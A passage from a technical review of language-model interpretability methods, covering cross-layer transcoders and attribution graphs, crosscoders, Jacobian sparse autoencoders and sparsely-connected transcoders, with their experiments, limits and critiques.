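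To study a single prompt, they hold the replacement model's attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run, and add to each layer whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct. These corrections guarantee that the result matches the original model exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the CLT is right.

Fixing these quantities makes the links linear, because attention and normalisation are the only nonlinear steps left between one feature and the next. A feature's input is then exactly the sum of its incoming links, up to its activation threshold. The links in a CLT are therefore linear by construction, and the MLP's nonlinearity is in the features. In the 2023 post, "linear" instead described how well a fitted map predicted the features.

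The resulting diagram, an attribution graph, has a node for each active feature, input token, error term and candidate output. A weighted link connects two nodes wherever one directly affects the other. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the right letters.

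Few features are active on each token, but their links can number in the millions even for a short prompt. The researchers therefore prune the graph, keeping the nodes and links that most influence the output. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so the researchers group similar features by hand to make it readable. The CLT's training does not encourage it to have few links, unlike the design in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*.

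Ameisen and colleagues tested their links by intervention, which the 2023 experiment did not do. They removed features from the original model and measured how much later features changed. The graph's estimates of influence ranked these effects fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. When they perturbed the repaired model and the original in the same way, the results were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

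Because attention patterns are held fixed, a graph also can't explain them. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" comes from the earlier "Sally", but not the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word.

Reconstruction is also still a weak point. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained CLTs on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base. They allowed 360 active features per token, rather than penalising activity, and let training decide how to divide them among the layers. This gave more complete graphs than a version of the earlier recipe that used 452 active features, and left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, against 32%. But 27% is still a lot. The middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct, with over 40% unexplained in layers 15 to 19 when every layer had the same allowance.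 This differs from the claim by Barez and colleagues that middle layers often show higher fidelity.

### Interference

An attribution graph explains one prompt. The dot-product formula was attractive because its links hold for all prompts. A CLT also has such links, which Ameisen and colleagues call virtual weights. The virtual weight between two CLT features is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of everything the earlier feature writes to the layers in between.

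In practice these weights are hard to interpret. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest weights led to features with no clear connection to games. The cause is interference, which arises because millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions. Their vectors cannot all be at right angles, so nearly every pair has a nonzero link.

Chance alone can make some of these links large. Two random unit vectors in a 512-dimensional space typically have a dot product of about 0.04, but the largest among a million random pairs would be about 0.2. Feature directions are not random, but a list of the strongest links can similarly include many that are large only by chance. A link between two features that are never active together has no effect, however large it is, as with the weight from "IN" to "utions" in the one-layer model.

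One fix is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the earlier feature is when the later one is active:

adjusted weight = V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

where V is the virtual weight, a_s and a_t are the activations of the earlier and the later feature, and E is the average over a body of text. With this adjustment, many more of the game feature's top links made sense.

The adjustment also brings back the dependence on co-occurrence that transcoders had seemed to remove. Ameisen and colleagues found that some tiny virtual weights received high adjusted values just because the two features were often active together. Conversely, if one feature inhibits another so strongly that the two are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. The subtraction in the 2023 "said" formula would vanish if the quotation feature always cancelled its target.

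Another fix is to look only at features active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features were interpretable. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 had positive links to features for sums ending in 5. This works because every input in the domain is known, which is rarely true of ordinary language.

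The CLT's addition features describe addition as a large table of special cases, but a model may well add numbers by a few general operations. In 2025 Lindsey, Chen and colleagues argued in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that transcoders "shatter" computation in this way. They tried replacing the MLP with a set of linear maps, each active on only some inputs. With the same number of active units, the smallest of these mixtures had a lower error in the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku than transcoders that took 1,024 times as much computation to train. On the 18-layer model, the mixtures also responded to small changes in the input more like the real MLP.

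To find out what each map does, Lindsey and colleagues trained SAEs before and after the layer and looked for the pairs of features that the map connected most strongly. This is close to the 2023 setup, but with many linear maps that switch on and off instead of a single W. The pairs were hard to interpret, and the researchers again suspected interference. They had more success with graphs of single prompts, although some maps in them seemed redundant, such as a "France" map that carried a "France" feature's influence to a "Paris" feature.

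## Crosscoders and Jacobian autoencoders: changing the features so that fewer links are needed

Riggs, Mitchell and Kaufman looked for links between fixed features. The number of links depends on the features as well as on the model. If a dictionary has a hundred features for the word "of", each for a different context, a later feature that depends on "of" needs a hundred links. From 2024, researchers tried changing the features instead, either by merging copies of the same feature or by penalizing links during training.

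### One feature for many layers

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that covers several layers at once. It has a single set of feature activations for each token, computed from all the layers together:

- Encoder: f = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗaₗ + b)
- Decoder: âₗ = Dₗf + dₗ, for each layer l

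Here aₗ is the model's activation vector at layer l and âₗ is its reconstruction. Each layer has its own encoder matrix Eₗ and decoder matrix Dₗ, and b and dₗ are biases. Because the decoders are separate, a feature can point in different directions in different layers. It counts as one feature because it is active on the same tokens in every layer.

With shared features, nobody would need the extra map between dictionaries that the 2023 plan for joining layers required.

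Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example. Features 1 and 2 are present in five consecutive layers, and the MLPs in the third and fourth layers combine them into feature 3, which is present in the last three layers. Separate SAEs would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features. Ten links would only connect a feature to its own copy in the next layer, and four more would connect features 1 and 2 to feature 3, two for each MLP. An ideal crosscoder would have three features and two links, from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 3.

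The basic crosscoder can't fully provide this picture, because its encoder reads from every layer, including those after the layer where a feature first appears. For circuit analysis, Lindsey and colleagues suggest features that read from one layer and write only to that layer and later ones. The cross-layer transcoder applies the same restriction to MLP outputs. Even with this restriction, Lindsey and colleagues warn that the causal description "likely differs from that of the underlying model". Such a crosscoder, like a cross-layer transcoder, could hide real links.

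To see whether layers share enough structure to make merging worthwhile, they trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of all the layers of an 18-layer model, and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. The training loss was

Σₗ ‖aₗ − âₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₗ ‖Dₗ,ᵢ‖

where Dₗ,ᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i at layer l. The penalty on a feature's activation grows with the total length of its decoder vectors, so a feature that persists through 18 layers costs about as much as 18 copies would. This keeps the comparison with SAEs fair. Merging saves places in the dictionary, which the crosscoder can use for other features.

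With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the SAEs. But each crosscoder feature needs weights for all 18 layers, and at large budgets the crosscoder took about twice as much training compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Its clearest advantage was that it needed far fewer active features to describe the whole model with a given error, because it counts a feature that persists across layers only once.

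A crosscoder feature can have decoder vectors in many layers and still draw on only a few. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) blanked out one layer at a time at the input of crosscoders trained on eight layers, and found that a feature's activation typically depended on only about two of them. They roughly doubled that number by making the layers share weights and by randomly hiding layers during training. Reading from few layers isn't necessarily a problem for tracing causes, since a cross-layer transcoder feature reads from only one layer by design.

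Another way to avoid copies is to remove whatever an earlier layer already predicts. In *RESAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear map (plus a constant) from one selected layer's activation vector to the next selected layer's, and trained the later SAE only on what the map failed to predict. On Gemma-2-9B, replacing several layers' activations at once with these SAEs' reconstructions harmed next-token prediction about half as much as using ordinary SAEs. On Pythia-1.4B, however, ordinary SAEs did better when few features were active. The linear map connects dense vectors, so it doesn't give a readable list of links between features.

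### A crosscoder across one MLP

Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder across a single MLP, which is the closest parallel to the 2023 experiment. Its encoder reads only the residual stream before the MLP. Its decoders reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output, whereas a transcoder reconstructs only the output.

Lindsey and colleagues then compared the lengths of each feature's two decoder vectors. The features fell into three clear groups: those that matter only before the MLP, those that both sides share, and those that appear only in the output, which they describe as "newly computed".

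Riggs and colleagues could not distinguish features the MLP passed on from new features it made by combining several others, because their two SAEs had unrelated dictionaries. A linear map can predict an output feature from one input feature if the MLP merely passed it on, but may not be able to if the MLP combined several features to make it. The 2023 pass rates of 78% to 99.1% count both kinds of feature together, so they could partly reflect copying.

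Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence that MLPs copy features. They compared the two decoder directions of features with substantial decoder vectors on both sides of the MLP. On average the directions were positively but weakly related, and the relation varied a lot between features. The researchers suggest that MLPs relay many features in a new direction without changing them nonlinearly. In an SAE trained only on the output, such a feature would look new.

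The crosscoder also shows which features feed into the newly computed ones. As with a transcoder, these links can be calculated from the encoder and decoder vectors. One new feature was active on words indicating uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Each of its strongest input features was active on certain words of this kind in certain contexts.

This looks much like the 2023 sum for "former", "old" and "young", in which several word-level features feed a more general one. Lindsey and colleagues say they often saw this pattern, but they call the observation anecdotal and give no count. The crosscoder's form also favours the pattern, because every feature in it is a weighted sum of the MLP's input followed by a ReLU. If the real MLP computes a new feature in a more complicated way, the crosscoder can only approximate it in that form.

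### Penalising links during training

Crosscoders merge copies, but nothing in their training limits how many different features feed into a new one. Farnik and colleagues' Jacobian SAEs (JSAEs) are trained to limit this number. JSAEs come in pairs, with one SAE on an MLP's input and one on its output, like F1 and F2 in 2023. Each SAE keeps only its k largest activations on a token, with k = 32 in the main experiments.

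Farnik and colleagues define the link from input feature j to output feature i as a slope, the change in i for a very small change in j. The table of all these slopes is called the Jacobian, J. The two SAEs train together on

Loss = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

where x and y are the MLP's input and output. The first two terms measure reconstruction error, and the third is an L1 penalty on the slopes. In 2023 the L1 penalty could change only W, because the SAEs were already fixed. A JSAE has no W. Its slopes follow from the exact path through the first decoder, the MLP and the second encoder, and since the MLP is fixed, training can reduce them only by changing the features.

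The obstacle was the size of J. With about 32,000 features on each side, it has around a billion entries for every token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens. But only k input features and k output features are active on a token, and the method sets the slopes for all other pairs to zero. That leaves k × k entries, or 1,024. A short formula gives them without any general-purpose differentiation:

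J = B · diag(GELU′(z)) · A

A and B are the same products of existing weights as in the exact formula for F2, restricted to the active features. The vector z holds the inputs to the MLP's hidden neurons, and GELU′ is the slope of the nonlinearity at each one. On Pythia-70m, training a JSAE pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary SAE, so the penalty added little to the time needed to train two SAEs.

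Making λ larger gives sparser links but worse reconstructions. In layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the best compromise was about λ = 0.5. The Jacobian was then far sparser than with ordinary SAEs, and the model's next-token loss with the reconstructions in place was only slightly worse. On Pythia-160m, quality declined once λ went above 1, almost entirely in the output SAE. The features were about as interpretable as ordinary ones, according to an automated test in which a language model checks whether a feature's description fits the tokens on which the feature is active.

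The links are harder to judge. One of the strongest in Pythia-410m joins two features that both activate on tokens like "didn" and "couldn", just before the "'t" of a negative contraction. This link is easy to interpret, but it looks more like the MLP passing a feature on than computing a new one. Farnik and colleagues found the strongest pairs generally interpretable and left a proper study of them to later work.

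As a control, they trained JSAEs on models whose weights they had reset to random values. A smaller share of slopes exceeded small thresholds in the trained models than in the random ones, and the JSAE penalty had a larger effect in the trained models. They concluded that models learn sparse computation.

A commenter on Farnik's post *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* objected that this measure depends on scale. Suppose training did nothing except halve the MLP's output. Every slope would halve too, so a slope of 0.015 would fall below a threshold of 0.01. The trained model would look sparser even though each output still depended on the same inputs in the same proportions. The commenter suggested a measure that ignores overall scale, but noted that stretching the activations along a single feature's direction could change even that measure.

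Farnik agreed with much of this, accepted that the comparison with random models needed more data, and said it wasn't a central claim of the paper (though it is in the abstract). The paper answers a related worry, that the penalty merely shrinks all the slopes. Compared with ordinary SAEs, JSAEs greatly reduced measures that depend on the many small slopes but had little effect on those that depend on the few largest, as expected if the links had become sparser. But this check used only a trained model, so it doesn't answer the objection to the comparison with random models.

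A more practical test is to cut links and measure how much the model's predictions change. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) did this in *SCALAR* on a toy four-layer model, removing the weakest links first. JSAEs scored 8.5% better than ordinary SAEs overall, but did better only in the two middle layers and worse in the outer two. *SCALAR* also proposed "staircase" SAEs, in which each layer can reuse the features of earlier layers. Across whole transformer blocks, these scored 63% better relative to the number of possible links but 29% worse in absolute terms, because reuse creates many more possible links.

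### Two senses of "linear"

A slope describes only the effect of small changes, so a large change could have a large effect even where the slope is near zero. To test this, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from an input feature's activation, a big change given the median activation of 2.5. In 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the slope predicted the size of the change in the output feature almost exactly.

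They also varied single input features over a wider range and plotted the output. Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines, 10% were flat up to a threshold and straight after it, and 2% were neither. Straight lines were more common with JSAEs than with ordinary SAEs, so the penalty seems to make the links more linear as well as fewer.

These figures describe curves in which one input feature varies on one token while all the others stay fixed. Riggs and colleagues asked whether one set of weights could predict an output feature on every token, with all the inputs varying together, so the figures do not confirm the 2023 result.

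Take an output y = gate × x. On a token where the gate is 2, y is a straight line in x with slope 2. On another token the gate is 0.5, and y is again a straight line, with slope 0.5. Varying the gate while holding x fixed also gives a straight line. The function passes every one-input test, yet no weighted sum can reproduce it. Suppose each input is either 1 or 3:

| Gate | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
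| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

For any weighted sum, the first two outputs must add up to the same total as the last two, because each pair of rows uses each input value once. Here the totals are 10 and 6, so no weighted sum can produce these outputs, even with a constant added.

The same could happen in a real MLP, because the term GELU′(z) in the formula for J changes from token to token. Many newer language models use gated MLPs, which multiply two functions of the input together inside the hidden layer. Farnik and colleagues tested only the older, ungated kind and expected the method to extend easily to gated ones.

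Figures in the paper's appendix give a rough idea of how much the slopes vary in practice. For a typical pair of features in layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the slope had an average size of 0.00068 and a standard deviation across tokens of 0.00026, or about 38% of that size. In layer 3 of Pythia-70m, the proportion was about 25%. These are ratios of medians, and half of the Pythia-410m pairs were active together on six tokens or fewer, so the true variation could be quite different. If these numbers are representative, one fixed weight would describe many links only approximately.

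The test also leaves out output features that were inactive on the token, so it can't show what would switch them on. In the preprint's abstract, Farnik and colleagues described MLPs as approximately linear when rewritten in terms of JSAE features. The abstract of the version they published at a conference in July 2025 doesn't include that sentence.

### One list of inputs for every context

JSAE links are sparse on each token, but an output feature can depend on different inputs on different tokens. The slopes of active pairs are also never exactly zero, so a reader still has to choose a cut-off. Jacob Drori tried to fix both problems in *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*. The post is dated 18 June 2025, according to its audio version, *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders preliminary findings* (2025).

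Drori thanks Riggs and Brinkmann, who had trained the SAEs for the 2023 experiment, for help early in the project. They encouraged Drori to think in terms of virtual weights, and suggested learning during training which links to keep, instead of estimating this at the beginning.

Drori's method gives every virtual weight a switch that is either on or off. Ignoring biases and the details of attention, the activations of a later set of features are

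F_later = σ(Σ (M ⊙ V) F_earlier)

where V contains the virtual weights, M contains a 1 or a 0 for each of them, ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry, and σ is the dictionary's activation function. The sum runs over all earlier dictionaries. The switches are the same for all inputs, so each feature has one fixed list of possible causes, as in the 2023 matrix.

An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so training adjusts a continuous value between 0 and 1 for each switch and rounds it when computing activations. A penalty on M turns off links that contribute little. Unlike the 2023 penalty on W, it doesn't pull the remaining weights towards zero. It can leave negative links on, but should turn off large links between features that are never active together, the interference that troubled Ameisen and colleagues.

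The method covers the whole network, with cross-layer transcoders for the MLPs and SAEs for the attention outputs. It takes the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model but computes almost everything else from earlier features, so errors in one layer carry over into the next. To keep the features close to what the model does, Drori also trains the same dictionaries the usual way, on the model's own activations, and penalises differences between the two versions.

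Drori tested this on Pythia-70m with dictionaries of 4,096 features. Allowing more links lowered the error, but it stayed high. Part of it remained even with every link switched on, because the errors of successive layers accumulated. Many features were dead. Ordinary dictionaries trained on the same model also had many dead features, which suggests a fault in the basic training, but the sparsely connected version had even more.

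Drori then examined features from a run with about 100 links per live feature. Some links made sense. For example, a feature for news about companies or countries drew on features for words like "business" and "corporation", for country names and for news outlet names. Other links did not make sense, such as one from a feature active on tokens after words like "digital" and "visual" to a feature active on tokens after a "y" token.

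One feature, for capitalised words after "of", had 169 inputs, most of which seemed to be active on "of" in different contexts. The computation probably needed only one "of" direction, but the dictionaries had split it into many narrow features (known as feature splitting). A simple rule can therefore need many links even if the method keeps only the ones that matter.

Better dictionaries might reduce the splitting, but Drori also cites an argument by Lucius Bushnaq that the problem may be fundamental. A model may use a general "animal" direction in one computation and a specific "elephant" direction in another. If a dictionary includes both and both activate on the word "elephant", it counts the shared part twice and reconstructs the activation badly. A dictionary with only the specific features avoids this, but anything that depends on animals in general needs a link from every animal feature.

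Drori's view of the approach changed little as a result. The features and links seemed fairly interpretable, but Drori doubted that they gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights between ordinary SAEs would. Drori acknowledged not having compared the two. Drori expected obvious gains only for features with fewer than 20 links.
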